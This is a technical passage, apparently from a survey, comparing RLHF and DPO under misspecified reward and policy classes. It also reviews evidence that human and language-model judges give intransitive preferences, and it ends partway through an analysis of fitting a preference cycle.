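Now suppose $\mathcal{F}$ is the larger class. In the example where RLHF does better, $\mathcal{F}$ contains the formality-only rewards and one function that scores the replies 2, 2 and 0. This function exaggerates the differences but gets the order right, so RLHF reaches 0.89 while DPO stays at 0.67. In the example where DPO does better, $\mathcal{F}$ still contains the extra function, but the policy must make the formal reply at least $e^{20}$ times as likely as the casual one. DPO stops at that minimum ratio, while RLHF goes to about $e^{40}$ because doubling the rewards has the same effect as halving the temperature. The penalised value falls slightly above the minimum ratio, so DPO does better by about 0.000005. Together, the examples prove that the ranking can go either way, but DPO's tiny advantage gives no reason to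 expect a large loss from a more flexible reward model.

### When fresh comparisons help

Developers can also run DPO online, asking judges to compare responses from the current policy as training proceeds, which brings the data closer to the responses that matter. Shi and colleagues study a sampling scheme for this called PILAF. It mixes pairs drawn from the current policy with pairs in which one response comes from a version of the policy pushed further from the reference policy and the other from a version pulled back towards it. The gradient of the online DPO loss then approximates the gradient of the penalised value. The approximation is good when the implicit reward is nearly correct, and it gets worse as rewards grow or the fit declines.

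A restricted policy class can prevent a good fit. In one of their examples, the formal and casual replies have reward 12, the mixed one has reward 0, and $\beta = 1$. The policy's only feature is formality, and it can make the formal reply at most $e^4$ times as likely as the casual one, or the reverse. The best policy in this class has an average true reward of about 10.6. Both ordinary DPO and online DPO with PILAF return the reference policy, which averages 8. If training tilts the policy towards the formal reply, the ties between formal and casual and the casual reply's wins over the mixed one push it back.

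Online sampling does help in another example, where the formal, casual and mixed replies have rewards 24, 12 and 0 and both classes have the same restriction. Offline DPO weights the three pairs equally and makes the formal reply only about 4.5 times as likely as the casual one, for an average true reward of 15.8. Online DPO draws both responses from the current policy, so it soon stops sampling the casual reply and loses most of the comparisons that push the policy away from formality. It then favours the formal reply as strongly as the policy class allows, and the average rises to 21.0.

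Online DPO's advantage in this example comes from new comparisons, which RLHF could also use. RLHF does no better than offline DPO here, so Shi and colleagues conclude that online DPO can beat both, but their version of RLHF never receives new comparisons. If it refitted its reward model to comparisons from each new policy, it would end at the same limit as online DPO.

### Why a policy has the harder target

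These examples treat a whole reply as a single choice. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and this makes the optimal policy more complicated than the reward. Shi and colleagues write the optimal probability of the next token $y_t$, given the prompt and the tokens so far, as

$$\pi^*(y_t \mid x, y_{0 \ldots t-1}) \propto \mu(y_t \mid x, y_{0 \ldots t-1})\; e^{q^*(y_t \mid x,\, y_{0 \ldots t-1})/\beta}.$$

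If $y_t$ ends the reply, $q^*$ is the true reward of the finished text. Otherwise it is

$$q^*(y_t \mid x, y_{0 \ldots t-1}) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mu(\cdot \mid x,\, y_{0 \ldots t})}\Big[e^{q^*(s \mid x,\, y_{0 \ldots t})/\beta}\Big],$$

where $s$ is the token after $y_t$. This is a soft value function. It summarises how good the possible continuations are, weighted by how likely the reference policy is to write them. Low temperatures give more weight to the best continuations, while at high temperatures the function is close to a plain average.

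Suppose a model can begin its reply by attempting a proof or by giving a plain answer, and the reference policy does each half the time. A successful proof has reward 1, a failed proof has reward 0, and the plain answer always has reward 0.5. The reference policy succeeds in 1% of its proof attempts. At $\beta = 1$, the value of starting a proof is 0.017, and the optimal policy starts one 38% of the time. At $\beta = 0.1$, the value is 0.54, and the optimal policy starts a proof 60% of the time. If the reference policy succeeded in only 0.5% of its attempts, that 60% would fall to 43%, even with the same rewards.

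A reward model for this task needs to recognise three kinds of finished reply, while a DPO policy has to encode, from the first token, how often the reference policy would go on to succeed and how much that matters at the chosen temperature. Shi and colleagues conclude that a policy is more likely to be inadequate than a reward model of the same size. They think this explains why developers can use small reward models but need large policies. InstructGPT, for example, had a 6-billion-parameter reward model and a 175-billion-parameter policy.

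RLHF still has the harder target, because its second stage is trained toward the same optimal policy as DPO. Its advantage is that it can learn what judges value before having to express this in token probabilities. If the policy then cannot match the optimum, RLHF sacrifices accuracy where this reduces reward least, whereas DPO sacrifices it where this best fits the comparisons.

### Sparse rewards and finite data

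Whether a method learns the reward or the policy can also matter when both model classes contain the truth, because a finite dataset may determine the reward more accurately than the policy. This cannot happen when the reward and policy share one set of features for whole responses, so Shi and colleagues build an example in which each response consists of two tokens.

The first token has $d$ features, but only $k$ of them affect its own contribution to the reward. The second token contributes through one feature, whose value depends on all $d$ features of the first token. A reward model can represent the two contributions separately, so its weights for the first token are sparse, with at most $k$ nonzero. The policy's choice of first token must also account for the reward from the second. The soft value of what follows adds a term for every feature, so all $d$ of the policy's weights for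 the first token can be nonzero. To isolate this effect, the example fixes the weights for the second token at their correct values, and every reply in the dataset repeats its first token as its second.

The table shows how the mean squared error in reward differences on the training pairs depends on the number of comparisons $n$, leaving out constants and a term for the confidence level.

| Method of fitting | Error |
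|---|---|
| Reward model with at most $k$ nonzero weights | $k \log d / n$ |
| Reward model with a penalty on the sum of absolute weights | $\sqrt{k \log d / n}$ |
| DPO by maximum likelihood | $d/n$ |

The first two rows are upper bounds, and for DPO there is a matching lower bound. When $k$ is much smaller than $d$, DPO needs far more comparisons than a reward model fitted by searching for the $k$ relevant weights. The reward model and the policy both have $d$ features here, whereas in the bounds of Nika and colleagues, RLHF's advantage came from the reward model having fewer features than the policy.

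How much this matters depends on how sparse real rewards are. Shi and colleagues cite Yao and colleagues, who found that a reward model on a frozen pretrained network could work well with 4.2% to 7.5% of its weights nonzero. With 4,096 features, that makes $k \log d$ between about 1,400 and 2,600. If the constants are similar, DPO's error would then be 1.6 to 2.9 times as large, a much smaller difference than the formulas suggest.

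The result also depends on the fitting method. Finding the best $k$ weights can require searching through subsets of features, which is generally impractical with thousands of features. Penalising the absolute values of the weights is computationally efficient, but its error bound, of order $\sqrt{k \log d/n}$, shrinks more slowly as $n$ grows. The lower bound for DPO, of order $d/n$, needs $n$ to be at least of order $d^2 \log d$, and at that size the penalty method's bound is the larger of the two. So the paper proves a separation only for the impractical method.

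The comparisons also contain as much information for DPO as for RLHF. In the construction, a learner could work out the dense part from the second token's features and subtract it, leaving only $k$ weights to find. Ordinary DPO does not do this, and the lower bound treats the policy's weights as $d$ arbitrary unknowns. The separation is therefore best understood as a limitation of the usual way of fitting a policy.

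Shi and colleagues extend the separation to the penalised value of the resulting policies. Leaving out constants, their lower bound on DPO's loss is $d^2/n$ and their upper bound on RLHF's is $\sqrt{k d \log d/n}$. DPO's bound exceeds RLHF's only when $n$ is below $d^3/(k \log d)$. With 4,096 features and the sparsity that Yao and colleagues measured, that threshold is below the number of comparisons the lower bound requires, so the theorem applies only to sparser rewards. The theorem also covers only two-token replies, although the argument about soft values holds for replies of any length.

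### How DPO can end below its starting point

In the example with a restricted policy, DPO did no better or worse than the reference policy. Gopalan et al. (ICLR 2026) show that DPO can also make the policy worse than the reference if the KL projection gives most weight to the wrong pairs.

Their example has a best, a middle and a worst response, with true rewards 3, 2 and 1. The policy has one parameter, which can make the best response more likely only by making the middle one less likely. The following table gives the results at $\beta = 1$ when RLHF has the true reward and DPO has unlimited comparisons, but only between the middle and worst responses.

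| Policy | Best | Middle | Worst | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.00 |
| DPO | 9% | 67% | 24% | 1.85 |
| RLHF | 67% | 9% | 24% | 2.42 |

DPO moves the policy almost exactly as far as RLHF does, but in the opposite direction. At $\beta = 0.1$, DPO almost always produces the middle response and its average goes back to nearly 2, while RLHF's average approaches 3.

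RLHF with an accurate reward cannot produce a policy with a lower average reward than the reference policy. The reference policy has no KL penalty, so any policy with a higher penalised value than the reference must also have a higher average reward. This guarantee no longer holds if the reward model is also wrong.

Better coverage does not necessarily prevent the problem. Song and colleagues proposed that DPO needs a reference policy that gives every response enough probability. Here the reference policy is uniform, so no policy can make any response more than three times as likely as the reference does, but the pair counts still move DPO in the wrong direction.

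### Extra variables to absorb the misfit

Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, a variant of DPO that adds an adjustable offset $\delta(x,y)$ to the implicit reward of each response. Unrestricted offsets could fit all the preferences by themselves, and the policy would learn nothing. AuxDPO therefore allows only offsets that would not change RLHF's policy if added to the true reward.

To find these offsets, they analyse small changes around the reference policy, which is accurate when $\beta$ is large. The best direction for RLHF then depends on the reward only through

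$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y \sim \mu}\big[r^*(x,y)\, \nabla \log \mu(y \mid x)\big],$$

where the gradient describes how each policy parameter changes the probability of a response. An offset makes no difference to RLHF if the same average, with $\delta$ in the place of $r^*$, is zero.

In their three-response example, this condition means that the best and middle responses must have the same offset. One can then split the true rewards exactly:

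$$(3,\,2,\,1) = (0.5,\,-0.5,\,0) + (2.5,\,2.5,\,1).$$

The first part is an implicit reward that the one-parameter policy can approximate, and the second is an allowed offset. AuxDPO can fit all the preferences with this combination, so its result no longer depends on how often each pair was compared. AuxDPO discards the offsets after training, and the remaining policy favours the best response, as RLHF's does. The comparisons must still link all three responses. If the data compare only the middle and worst responses, an offset alone can fit every choice, so the data don't determine the policy.

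The practical version of AuxDPO has two offsets per comparison and penalises violations of the condition instead of enforcing it strictly. This is quite far from the theory when the dataset is small relative to the model. If there are fewer offsets than policy parameters, the gradients for the responses in the data will often be linearly independent. Then only zero offsets satisfy the condition exactly, and a strict version of AuxDPO would be ordinary DPO. With a finite penalty, the offsets give each comparison some slack, which may help for reasons unrelated to the geometry.

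Gopalan and colleagues test AuxDPO on Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 0.6B. One measure is how often a model scores the preferred response above the rejected one. They apply it to RewardBench 2, a set of preference comparisons, and to MMLU-Pro, whose multiple-choice questions they turn into pairs of right and wrong answers. They train either on part of the same benchmark or on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. AuxDPO does better than DPO on this measure in all 12 combinations of model, benchmark and training data.

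They also let Llama 3.1 8B answer the MMLU-Pro questions itself. Its accuracy is 25.4% before preference training.

| Training data | DPO | AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 27.1% | 39.3% |
| Part of MMLU-Pro | 46.6% | 52.0% |

These gains are substantial, but the main results compare AuxDPO only with DPO and two of its variants. They include no two-stage RLHF baseline, so they do not confirm the theory's prediction that AuxDPO recovers RLHF's policy.

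### A claim that DPO always has the larger bias

*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026), a doctoral thesis at the University of Hong Kong, makes a stronger claim. It measures the departure of preferences from Bradley–Terry with $\gamma$, the largest difference between a true preference probability and the one that the best-fitting reward implies. According to the thesis, if the reward model has enough capacity, DPO's loss is at least of order $\gamma$, while RLHF's is at most of order $\gamma^2$. RLHF would then be much more accurate when $\gamma$ is small.

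The argument does not support this conclusion. For DPO, Guo considers preferences in which a fraction $\gamma$ of the labels are random. The fitted reward $r$ then satisfies

$$\sigma\big(r(y_w) - r(y_l)\big) = (1-\gamma)\,\sigma\big(r^*(y_w) - r^*(y_l)\big) + \frac{\gamma}{2},$$

which differs from the true reward by an amount proportional to $\gamma$. But a reward model trained on the same comparisons minimises the same loss, so with enough capacity it satisfies the same equation. If $\gamma = 0.1$ and the true rewards of two responses differ by 1, both methods learn a difference of about 0.885.

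The thesis avoids this by assuming that the reward class contains a function within order $\gamma^2$ of the true reward. But maximum likelihood may not choose that function, and more capacity only helps the model reproduce the random labels more accurately. The claim also conflicts with Shi and colleagues' proof that the two methods tie when their classes match. That proof relies only on the two losses being the same, so it also applies to noisy labels.

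A second difficulty is that DPO's loss also falls like $\gamma^2$ if it is measured in penalised value. With two equally likely responses and $\beta = 1$, the reward error above lowers penalised value by about 0.0013. Halving $\gamma$ reduces this loss to about 0.0003, roughly a quarter. The thesis has an appendix with full proofs of several results from the same chapter, but the table of contents lists no proof of this one.

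Guo does report simulations in which RLHF performs better. With 500 items and the widest reward model, the average rewards over 50 trials were as follows.

| Departure $\gamma$ | DPO | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.944 | 0.942 |
| 0.1 | 0.824 | 0.886 |
| 0.2 | 0.734 | 0.841 |

RLHF has a clear advantage in the simulations, though a smaller one with a narrow reward model. But when $\gamma$ doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, RLHF's loss relative to clean data rises from 0.056 to 0.101, a factor of 1.8, whereas a loss proportional to $\gamma^2$ would rise by a factor of four. The simulations are evidence that using a reward model can make training more robust to noise in some settings, but they do not establish why.

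### Experiments that restrict one model at a time

Shi and colleagues also test their four cases on GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter language model from 2019. They first train it on 5,000 question-and-answer examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about the safety and quality of replies. A separate GPT-2 model that scores harmlessness serves as the true reward, so they can measure exactly how good each policy is. They repeat every experiment with three random seeds.

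When the reward model is adequate, RLHF uses the true reward itself. The inadequate reward model is a language model with an added scoring layer, and only that layer and the network's last block are trained. An adequate policy can change all its parameters, while an inadequate one has the first half of its blocks frozen. RLHF and online DPO train on 10,000 prompts and are evaluated on another 2,000.

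| Restricted model | Better method |
|---|---|
| Policy only | RLHF |
| Reward model only | Online DPO |
| Both | Online DPO |

When neither model is restricted, RLHF gains a clear advantage as the true reward is scaled up, from 0.4 to 1 to 4 times its original size. This agrees with the paper's analysis of online DPO, whose gradient is a poor guide to the penalised value when reward differences are large. The two methods have the same optimum in this case, but they may not approach it equally fast in finite training.

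The results match the theory, but the experiment with a restricted reward model varies more than capacity. Online DPO receives exact preference probabilities from the true reward for every pair it generates, while the restricted reward model learns from the dataset's own safety labels on about 9,000 comparisons. The reward model therefore has less information, a somewhat different target and fewer trainable parameters, any of which could explain why RLHF does worse. The experiment with a restricted policy avoids this problem because both methods use the true reward.

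In another experiment, Shi and colleagues train a reward model and a DPO policy from the same starting model on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, once with labels for the better reply and once with labels for the safer one. Both models reach at least 85% accuracy on their training data. When comparisons are scarce, the separate reward model predicts preferences better than DPO's implicit reward for both kinds of label. The experiment uses ordinary training with no search for sparse weights, so the result supports the general idea that rewards are easier to learn than policies but does little to test the sparse-reward theorem.

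### Larger models and the case they resemble

In experiments with larger models, DPO also learned the reward less well than a dedicated reward model. Shi and colleagues cite Razin and colleagues, who found this when they trained Gemma, Qwen and Llama models on UltraFeedback and on mathematics problems. They also cite experiments by Swamy and colleagues, in which policies had to be larger to avoid misfit. With Pythia 1.4B, collecting data online improved DPO only slightly, which fits the prediction that fresh comparisons cannot make up for a restricted policy.

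Swamy and colleagues suggest that this happens when a good reply is easier to recognise than to write. A simple reward model can then rule out many policies, so with limited data RLHF searches a smaller set than DPO, containing only the policies that are optimal for some simple reward. This makes no difference with unlimited data and matching reward and policy classes.

Older comparisons disagreed, partly because their reward models differed in quality. In the original DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO beat PPO-based RLHF, but according to Shi and colleagues the reward model was fairly weak, a GPT-2 Large model trained for only three passes through the data. In 2024, Xu and colleagues found that RLHF did better than DPO with Llama models when the reward signal was perfect. Careful implementation also helped PPO beat DPO consistently, with large batches, normalised reward estimates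 and a gradually updated reference policy. In the same year, Ivison and colleagues found that RLHF could beat DPO on the Tulu 2 models if it had a good reward model.

Shi and colleagues match each of these results to one of their cases after the fact. None of the cited comparisons establishes whether the reward class contained the true reward or the policy class contained the optimal policy, and nobody knows the true reward behind real human judgements. Shi and colleagues could have explained almost any outcome, because they can take a win for RLHF as a sign of a good reward model and a win for DPO as a sign of a weak one.

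Language-model training most likely belongs to the case where both classes are inadequate, since both networks have a fixed size and there is no reason for human preferences to fall exactly within either class. Shi and colleagues add that developers rarely use a reward model larger than the policy. But a policy class can be at least as large without being more capable, because the policy has to represent soft values at every token while the reward model only scores finished replies. Each class may be able to express preferences that the other cannot, and the theory gives no ranking in that case. The choice then depends on which method learns the more accurate reward for the responses its policy will produce, which developers can check by collecting new judgements of those responses.

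## Evidence that preference data are inconsistent

The comparison of RLHF with DPO so far is based on the assumption that a true reward exists. Whether one exists depends on the judges, who may be individuals, groups of annotators or language models.

To show that no reward exists, a study needs repeated labels on every pair among at least three responses to one prompt. Suppose the true preferences are those of Condorcet's example, where each response beats the next two-thirds of the time. With $k$ labels per pair, the estimated cycle sum has a standard error of about $3.7/\sqrt k$, so a study needs about 25 labels per pair for an 80% chance of distinguishing the true sum, 2.08, from zero. If each response beats the next only 55% of the time, the study needs about 260 labels per pair.

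### Single people

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether individuals have cyclic preferences. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, reported that some people make consistent and predictable intransitive choices under the right conditions. His best-known experiment used five gambles. The first paid $5 with probability 7/24, and each of the others paid 25 cents less than the one before but was slightly more likely to win, down to $4 with probability 11/24. Participants saw the probabilities as sectors of a disc, so neighbouring gambles looked about equally likely to win, and many people chose the one with the larger prize. The difference in probability between the first and last gambles was obvious, and the same people often chose the last.

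Each participant chose between every pair 20 times, and most showed the predicted pattern. But Tversky had selected these eight people from 18 volunteers because a pretest suggested that they might choose this way, so the experiment doesn't show how common such people are. The mechanism could plausibly apply to written answers if a judge picks the better-written answer unless the other is clearly more accurate.

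Tversky's statistical analysis was also controversial. Birnbaum and Gutierrez explain in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order* (2007) that it did not allow participants to have different true preference orders. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober reconsidered his data in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011) and argued that there was still no unambiguous evidence of individuals with intransitive preferences.

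They model a person as having a strict ranking at any moment, but one that can change between choices. A single ranking can agree with at most two of the statements "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A". Averaging over rankings therefore gives

$$P(A \succ B) + P(B \succ C) + P(C \succ A) \le 2.$$

A person who chose A over B, B over C and C over A two-thirds of the time could still have a transitive ranking at every moment, because Condorcet's three probabilities add up to exactly 2, the most that a mixture of transitive rankings allows. Regenwetter and colleagues found that such a mixture fits the data from many of the studies designed to produce intransitive choices. With three options this is a lenient test, because the sum only has to be between 1 and 2, and three random numbers between 0 and 1 would meet that condition two-thirds of the time.

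Even if this defence of transitivity is correct, the reward model can still be misspecified. Bradley–Terry is only a special case of a mixture of rankings, and it cannot represent Condorcet's probabilities.

Average choices can also hide real cycles. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A on half of all days, and has the reverse preferences on the other half. On average, each option beats each of the others half the time, so a reward that is equal for all three fits the averages perfectly, although the person's preferences are never transitive. To detect the cycles, a researcher has to look at the whole pattern of answers from one session and repeat questions to estimate how often people make mistakes. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, contrasts two ways of analysing such data and points out that Regenwetter and colleagues assume a new random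 draw from the mixture of preferences for every choice.

Observing few cycles doesn't prove that people have stable rankings, because random procedures for choosing among three options also produce transitive choices with fairly high probability (Rubinstein and Segal, 2012). However, *Risky decision making* (2016) described the earlier evidence for systematic intransitivity as not decisive. Most of this research concerns gambles, so it is weak evidence about how people judge text.

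Machine-learning papers often cite Tversky when they propose models of cyclic preferences. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) cite him in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* and test their model on synthetic data that mix transitive and cyclic preferences. Zhang and colleagues also cite him and test cycles on their own dataset, CyclicPreference. These tests check whether a model can represent cycles, but they don't measure how often annotators produce them.

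### What agreement rates can show

Researchers usually measure agreement among annotators by how often two people choose the same response. In its 2022 paper on InstructGPT, OpenAI reported that the labellers who produced its training data agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and that a separate group of labellers did so about 77% of the time.

An agreement rate of 73% between judges is compatible with Bradley–Terry. If each judge picks the better response with probability $p$, two independent judges agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. If all pairs are equally difficult, 73% agreement corresponds to $p \approx 0.84$, or a reward difference of about 1.65.

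The average agreement rate can be the same whether or not a reward function can represent the preferences. Two people drawn at random from a large population with Condorcet's three rankings agree on any given pair 56% of the time. If three responses instead have rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, two judges who follow the Bradley–Terry model also agree 56% of the time, averaged over the three pairs.

Asking the same annotators again would help explain why they disagree. If they repeat their own choices but differ from each other, they probably have different standards. If they contradict themselves as often as they contradict others, careless labelling or near-ties are more likely. But both kinds of disagreement can occur whether or not a reward exists, so we can't use either to determine whether one does.

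### How likely a random panel is to form a cycle

Without good measurements, one can ask how often cycles would arise if annotators' rankings were random. Liu and colleagues suppose that each of $m$ annotators independently draws a strict ranking of $n$ responses, and that a majority vote decides every pair. In the simplest version all rankings are equally likely, an assumption known in voting theory as impartial culture. For $m \ge 3$ and $n \ge 3$, they prove that

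$$P(\text{at least one majority cycle}) \ge 1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n},$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants that don't depend on the number of annotators.

Three annotators ranking three responses can produce $6^3 = 216$ equally likely combinations of rankings. A majority cycle appears only if each annotator holds a different one of the three rankings in Condorcet's example, or each holds a different one of the three reversed rankings. That covers 12 combinations, so the probability of a cycle is 1/18, or 5.6%.

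We can split a larger set of responses into separate groups of three. Under impartial culture the groups are independent, so the probability that no group contains a cycle is $(17/18)^{n/3}$ when the number of responses, $n$, is a multiple of three. The probability of at least one cycle is therefore at least 16% with nine responses, 44% with 30 and 85% with 99. The true probabilities are higher because responses from different groups can also form cycles.

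Liu and colleagues extend the theorem to the Luce model, in which some responses are better than others. Each response $i$ has a positive weight $\lambda_i$, and an annotator ranks the responses from the top down, choosing each time among those remaining with probability proportional to their weights. The same bound holds as long as all the weights lie between fixed limits, although the constants depend on these limits and on the number of annotators. They conclude that, with high probability, a reward model cannot capture human preferences accurately.

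This conclusion is too strong, because the Luce model implies Bradley–Terry. A new annotator ranks response $i$ above response $j$ with probability $\lambda_i/(\lambda_i + \lambda_j)$, which is the Bradley–Terry formula with rewards $\log \lambda_i$ and $\log \lambda_j$. A reward therefore fits the population of possible annotators exactly. The cycles arise because the same small panel judges every pair. If three responses have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, a panel of three forms a majority cycle about 1.1% of the time, and a panel of 101 does so less than once in a million.

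The theorem's implications for preference learning therefore depend on who supplies additional labels. If a developer keeps asking the same three people, the data approach that panel's vote shares, which may be cyclic. The cycles disappear if each label comes from a new annotator, because the data then approach the Luce probabilities.

Because the weights have fixed limits, a set of responses must also contain more near-ties as it grows. This may be reasonable for a hundred samples from one policy, but we can infer little from it about datasets with only a few responses per prompt. A single cycle anywhere also counts as a failure in the theorem, and 99 responses contain 156,849 triples in which one could occur.

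However, the Luce model leaves out some sources of real inconsistency, including groups of annotators with different stable values, which can cause cycles even in an unlimited population, and people whose own preferences are cyclic. In another calculation, Liu and colleagues allow for groups by choosing at random what share of the population holds each of the six possible rankings of three responses. About 6% of these mixtures contain a majority cycle, but this figure is hard to apply to real annotators because the calculation assumes every mixture is equally likely.

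### Model judges

Developers also use language models as judges, which are easier to test because they can compare every pair many times. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used two OpenAI models to judge responses to instructions from AlpacaEval, a benchmark for instruction following. They ran each pair twice in each order and averaged the results. The table shows the percentage of instructions on which a judge's verdicts on three models' responses were not transitive.

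| Quality of the three models | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Clear gaps between first, second and third | 3.98% | 21.37% |
| First clearly better, other two similar | 5.96% | 22.48% |
| First two similar, third clearly worse | 3.98% | 22.86% |
| First and second similar, second and third similar | 8.45% | 20.87% |

A judge that chose by coin flip would produce a cycle 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo did only slightly better than chance. GPT-4-Turbo was far more consistent, and was least consistent when comparing similar models. Both judges are now old. Current models may produce even fewer cycles, since the stronger judge produced far fewer than the weaker one, but these figures cannot establish that.

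Part of the inconsistency comes from position bias, the tendency to favour a response because of its place in the prompt. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, position bias affected at least one of the three comparisons on more than 96% of instructions. With GPT-4-Turbo, presenting the responses in both orders reduced non-transitivity by 17% to 44% compared with a random order. But some cycles remained on instructions where the order never changed GPT-4-Turbo's preference, so position bias cannot explain all of the inconsistency.

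Changing the judge's prompt did little to reduce non-transitive verdicts. Xu and colleagues found that a checklist slightly lowered their number, while asking the judge to reason step by step or allowing ties raised it. *ELSPR* (2025) also describes the gains from better prompts as limited, and instead tries to remove non-transitive preferences from the data used to train model judges.

Counting cycles also ignores how strong they are. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A with probability 51% each, the cycle sum is only 0.12, and equal rewards fit these probabilities almost perfectly. If a developer records only the winner of each comparison, these slight preferences become three certain ones, and every reward function gets at least one of them wrong.

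Averaging over instructions hides cycles too. Xu and colleagues compared 20 models and found no cycles in GPT-4-Turbo's overall win rates, which differed only slightly from what Bradley–Terry predicts. For example, GPT-4-Turbo won half its comparisons with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o won 68% against Claude 3 Opus, so Bradley–Terry predicts that GPT-4-Turbo would also win 68% against Claude 3 Opus. It won 72%. This is reassuring for rankings of models, but reward models have to score individual responses to individual prompts.

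### Are the cycles concentrated on a few prompts?

*Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026) looked at individual inputs, using 30 documents from SummEval, a dataset of machine-written summaries, with eight summaries of each document. Four model judges compared every pair of summaries of the same document three times on each of four criteria. Eight summaries form 56 triples. The table gives the results for coherence. Its last column, calculated for this report, shows how many documents would contain a cycle if the same number of cycles were scattered independently.

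| Judge | Cyclic triples | Documents with a cycle | Expected if scattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.8% | 33% | 36% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.4% | 47% | 54% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 2.2% | 50% | 71% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 4.1% | 50% | 90% |

Gupta and Kumar describe the violations as "sparse noise" but say elsewhere that they are not random noise. For Llama, random scatter explains the number of affected documents quite well. Mistral's cycles are much more concentrated. About a quarter of its cycles on this criterion came from a single document, where 17 of the 56 triples were cyclic. Coin flips would give 14 on average, so the judge had essentially no consistent ranking of those summaries.

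Even so, clustering doesn't prove that a judge has stable cyclic preferences. Reversing the verdict on two items in an otherwise perfect ranking creates a cycle with each item ranked between them, so a judge who mistakenly prefers the worst of eight summaries to the best produces six cycles. Gupta and Kumar also tried to repair the rankings by reversing as few verdicts as possible, but this did not consistently bring them closer to human rankings.

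Rates also vary with the judge and the task. *Who can we trust?* (2026) reports substantial differences between judges and between criteria on SummEval. At the low end, *Structuring license permissiveness from pairwise comparisons* (2026) had three models judge which of two software licences was more permissive and found cycles in 1% of the 129,766 possible triples of 93 licences, or about 1,300 cycles. But the ranking that agreed with the most verdicts contradicted only 8 of the 3,757 verdicts on which all three models agreed. A reward can therefore order nearly all the clear cases correctly even though it cannot fit every verdict.

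Some published rates are higher partly because they count more kinds of inconsistency. *TrustJudge* (2025) also counts cases where A ties with B and B ties with C, but A doesn't tie with C. A reward function can produce this pattern. If A, B and C have rewards of 0.8, 0.4 and 0, and the judge calls any difference below 0.5 a tie, it will prefer A to C but call the other two pairs ties.

Repeating the comparisons helps to separate stable cycles from noise. In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) measure consistency within a run by counting cycles and consistency between runs by comparing the resulting rankings. A judge can be perfectly consistent on one measure and inconsistent on the other. For example, a judge that picks a new random ranking for every run never produces a cycle within a run, though its rankings are worthless, and one that gives the same cyclic verdicts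 every time is perfectly stable even though no reward fits those verdicts. When they tested three models on deciding who should get homelessness services or emergency care first, Llama had the fewest cycles but Qwen's rankings were the most stable.

### Inconsistency that the data cannot reveal

Many datasets contain too few comparisons for any of these tests. Pokharel and colleagues note that if a study compares each pair with probability $p$, it observes all three pairs in a triple with probability $p^3$. Comparing 10% of the pairs therefore leaves only 0.1% of the triples to check. For InstructGPT, OpenAI collected a full ranking from each annotator, but one ranking cannot contain a cycle, even if the same person would have chosen cyclically when comparing the responses two at a time.

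A dataset with only one pair per prompt contains no triples. Suppose judges choose among formal, friendly and brief replies. On every prompt, they prefer formal to friendly, friendly to brief, and brief to formal, each two-thirds of the time. But the dataset includes only one of these pairs for each prompt, and each pair appears on a third of the prompts.

A reward model that can score the styles differently on each prompt fits these data exactly. On some prompts it scores the formal reply 0.69 above the friendly one, on others the friendly reply 0.69 above the brief one, and on the rest the brief reply 0.69 above the formal one. A smaller model whose reward for each style cannot vary by prompt does best when it gives all three styles equal rewards. It then predicts 50% for every pair, and its average loss is 0.693, compared with 0.637 for the flexible model.

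Repeated labels on the two missing pairs, even for one prompt, would show that no true reward exists. Without them, a developer who saw the loss fall as the reward model grew would naturally conclude that the true reward was outside the smaller class, and more prompts of the same kind would strengthen that conclusion.

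## What RLHF and DPO learn when no reward exists

Suppose a developer collects the missing pairs and finds a cycle in which judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each two-thirds of the time, as in Condorcet's example. Neither RLHF nor DPO can represent this cycle, but both still return a policy. They return the same policy if both can represent any reward for the three responses.

DPO's implicit reward also assigns one number to each response, so its differences sum to zero around the cycle. The log-odds in the data sum to 2.08, so even a larger network can't fit them exactly.

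### Fitting the cycle

If the reward model is a lookup table, the policy can give the three responses any probabilities, and each pair makes up a third of the data, then the loss is lowest when all three rewards are equal. Raising A's reward slightly would improve the prediction against B and worsen the prediction against C by the same amount. Both methods therefore predict 50% for every pair, while the rate in the data is 67%. Because the reward is constant, RLHF's policy stays at the reference policy $\mu$, and DPO's policy also ends at $\mu$.

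Equal rewards lose 0.057 nats more per comparison than a predictor that gives the true 67% for each pair (a nat is the unit of information when logarithms are natural), and no reward does better on fresh comparisons in the same mix. This extra loss is approximation error, so it is the same at a thousand comparisons as at a billion. In the theorem of Nika and colleagues, DPO could avoid such an error because its policy class was richer than the reward class, but here the error remains in full even with the richest possible class.

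### The choice of pairs decides the winner

Now let A–B pairs make up half the data and the other two pairs a quarter each. By symmetry C's reward ends up halfway between the other two, at some distance $d$ from each, and setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

$$2\sigma(2d) + \sigma(d) = \tfrac{5}{3}, \qquad d \approx 0.134.$$

With the same judges, both methods rank A first, then C, then B, and A is about 0.27 ahead of B. The table shows the same calculation for other mixes.

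| Pairs in the dataset | Fitted order | First ahead of last by | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | All equal | 0 | 0.057 |
| Half A–B, a quarter each of the others | A, C, B | 0.27 | 0.051 |
| Half B–C, a quarter each of the others | B, A, C | 0.27 | 0.051 |
| Half C–A, a quarter each of the others | C, B, A | 0.27 | 0.051 |
| Half A–B, half B–C, no C–A | A, B, C | 1.39 | 0 |

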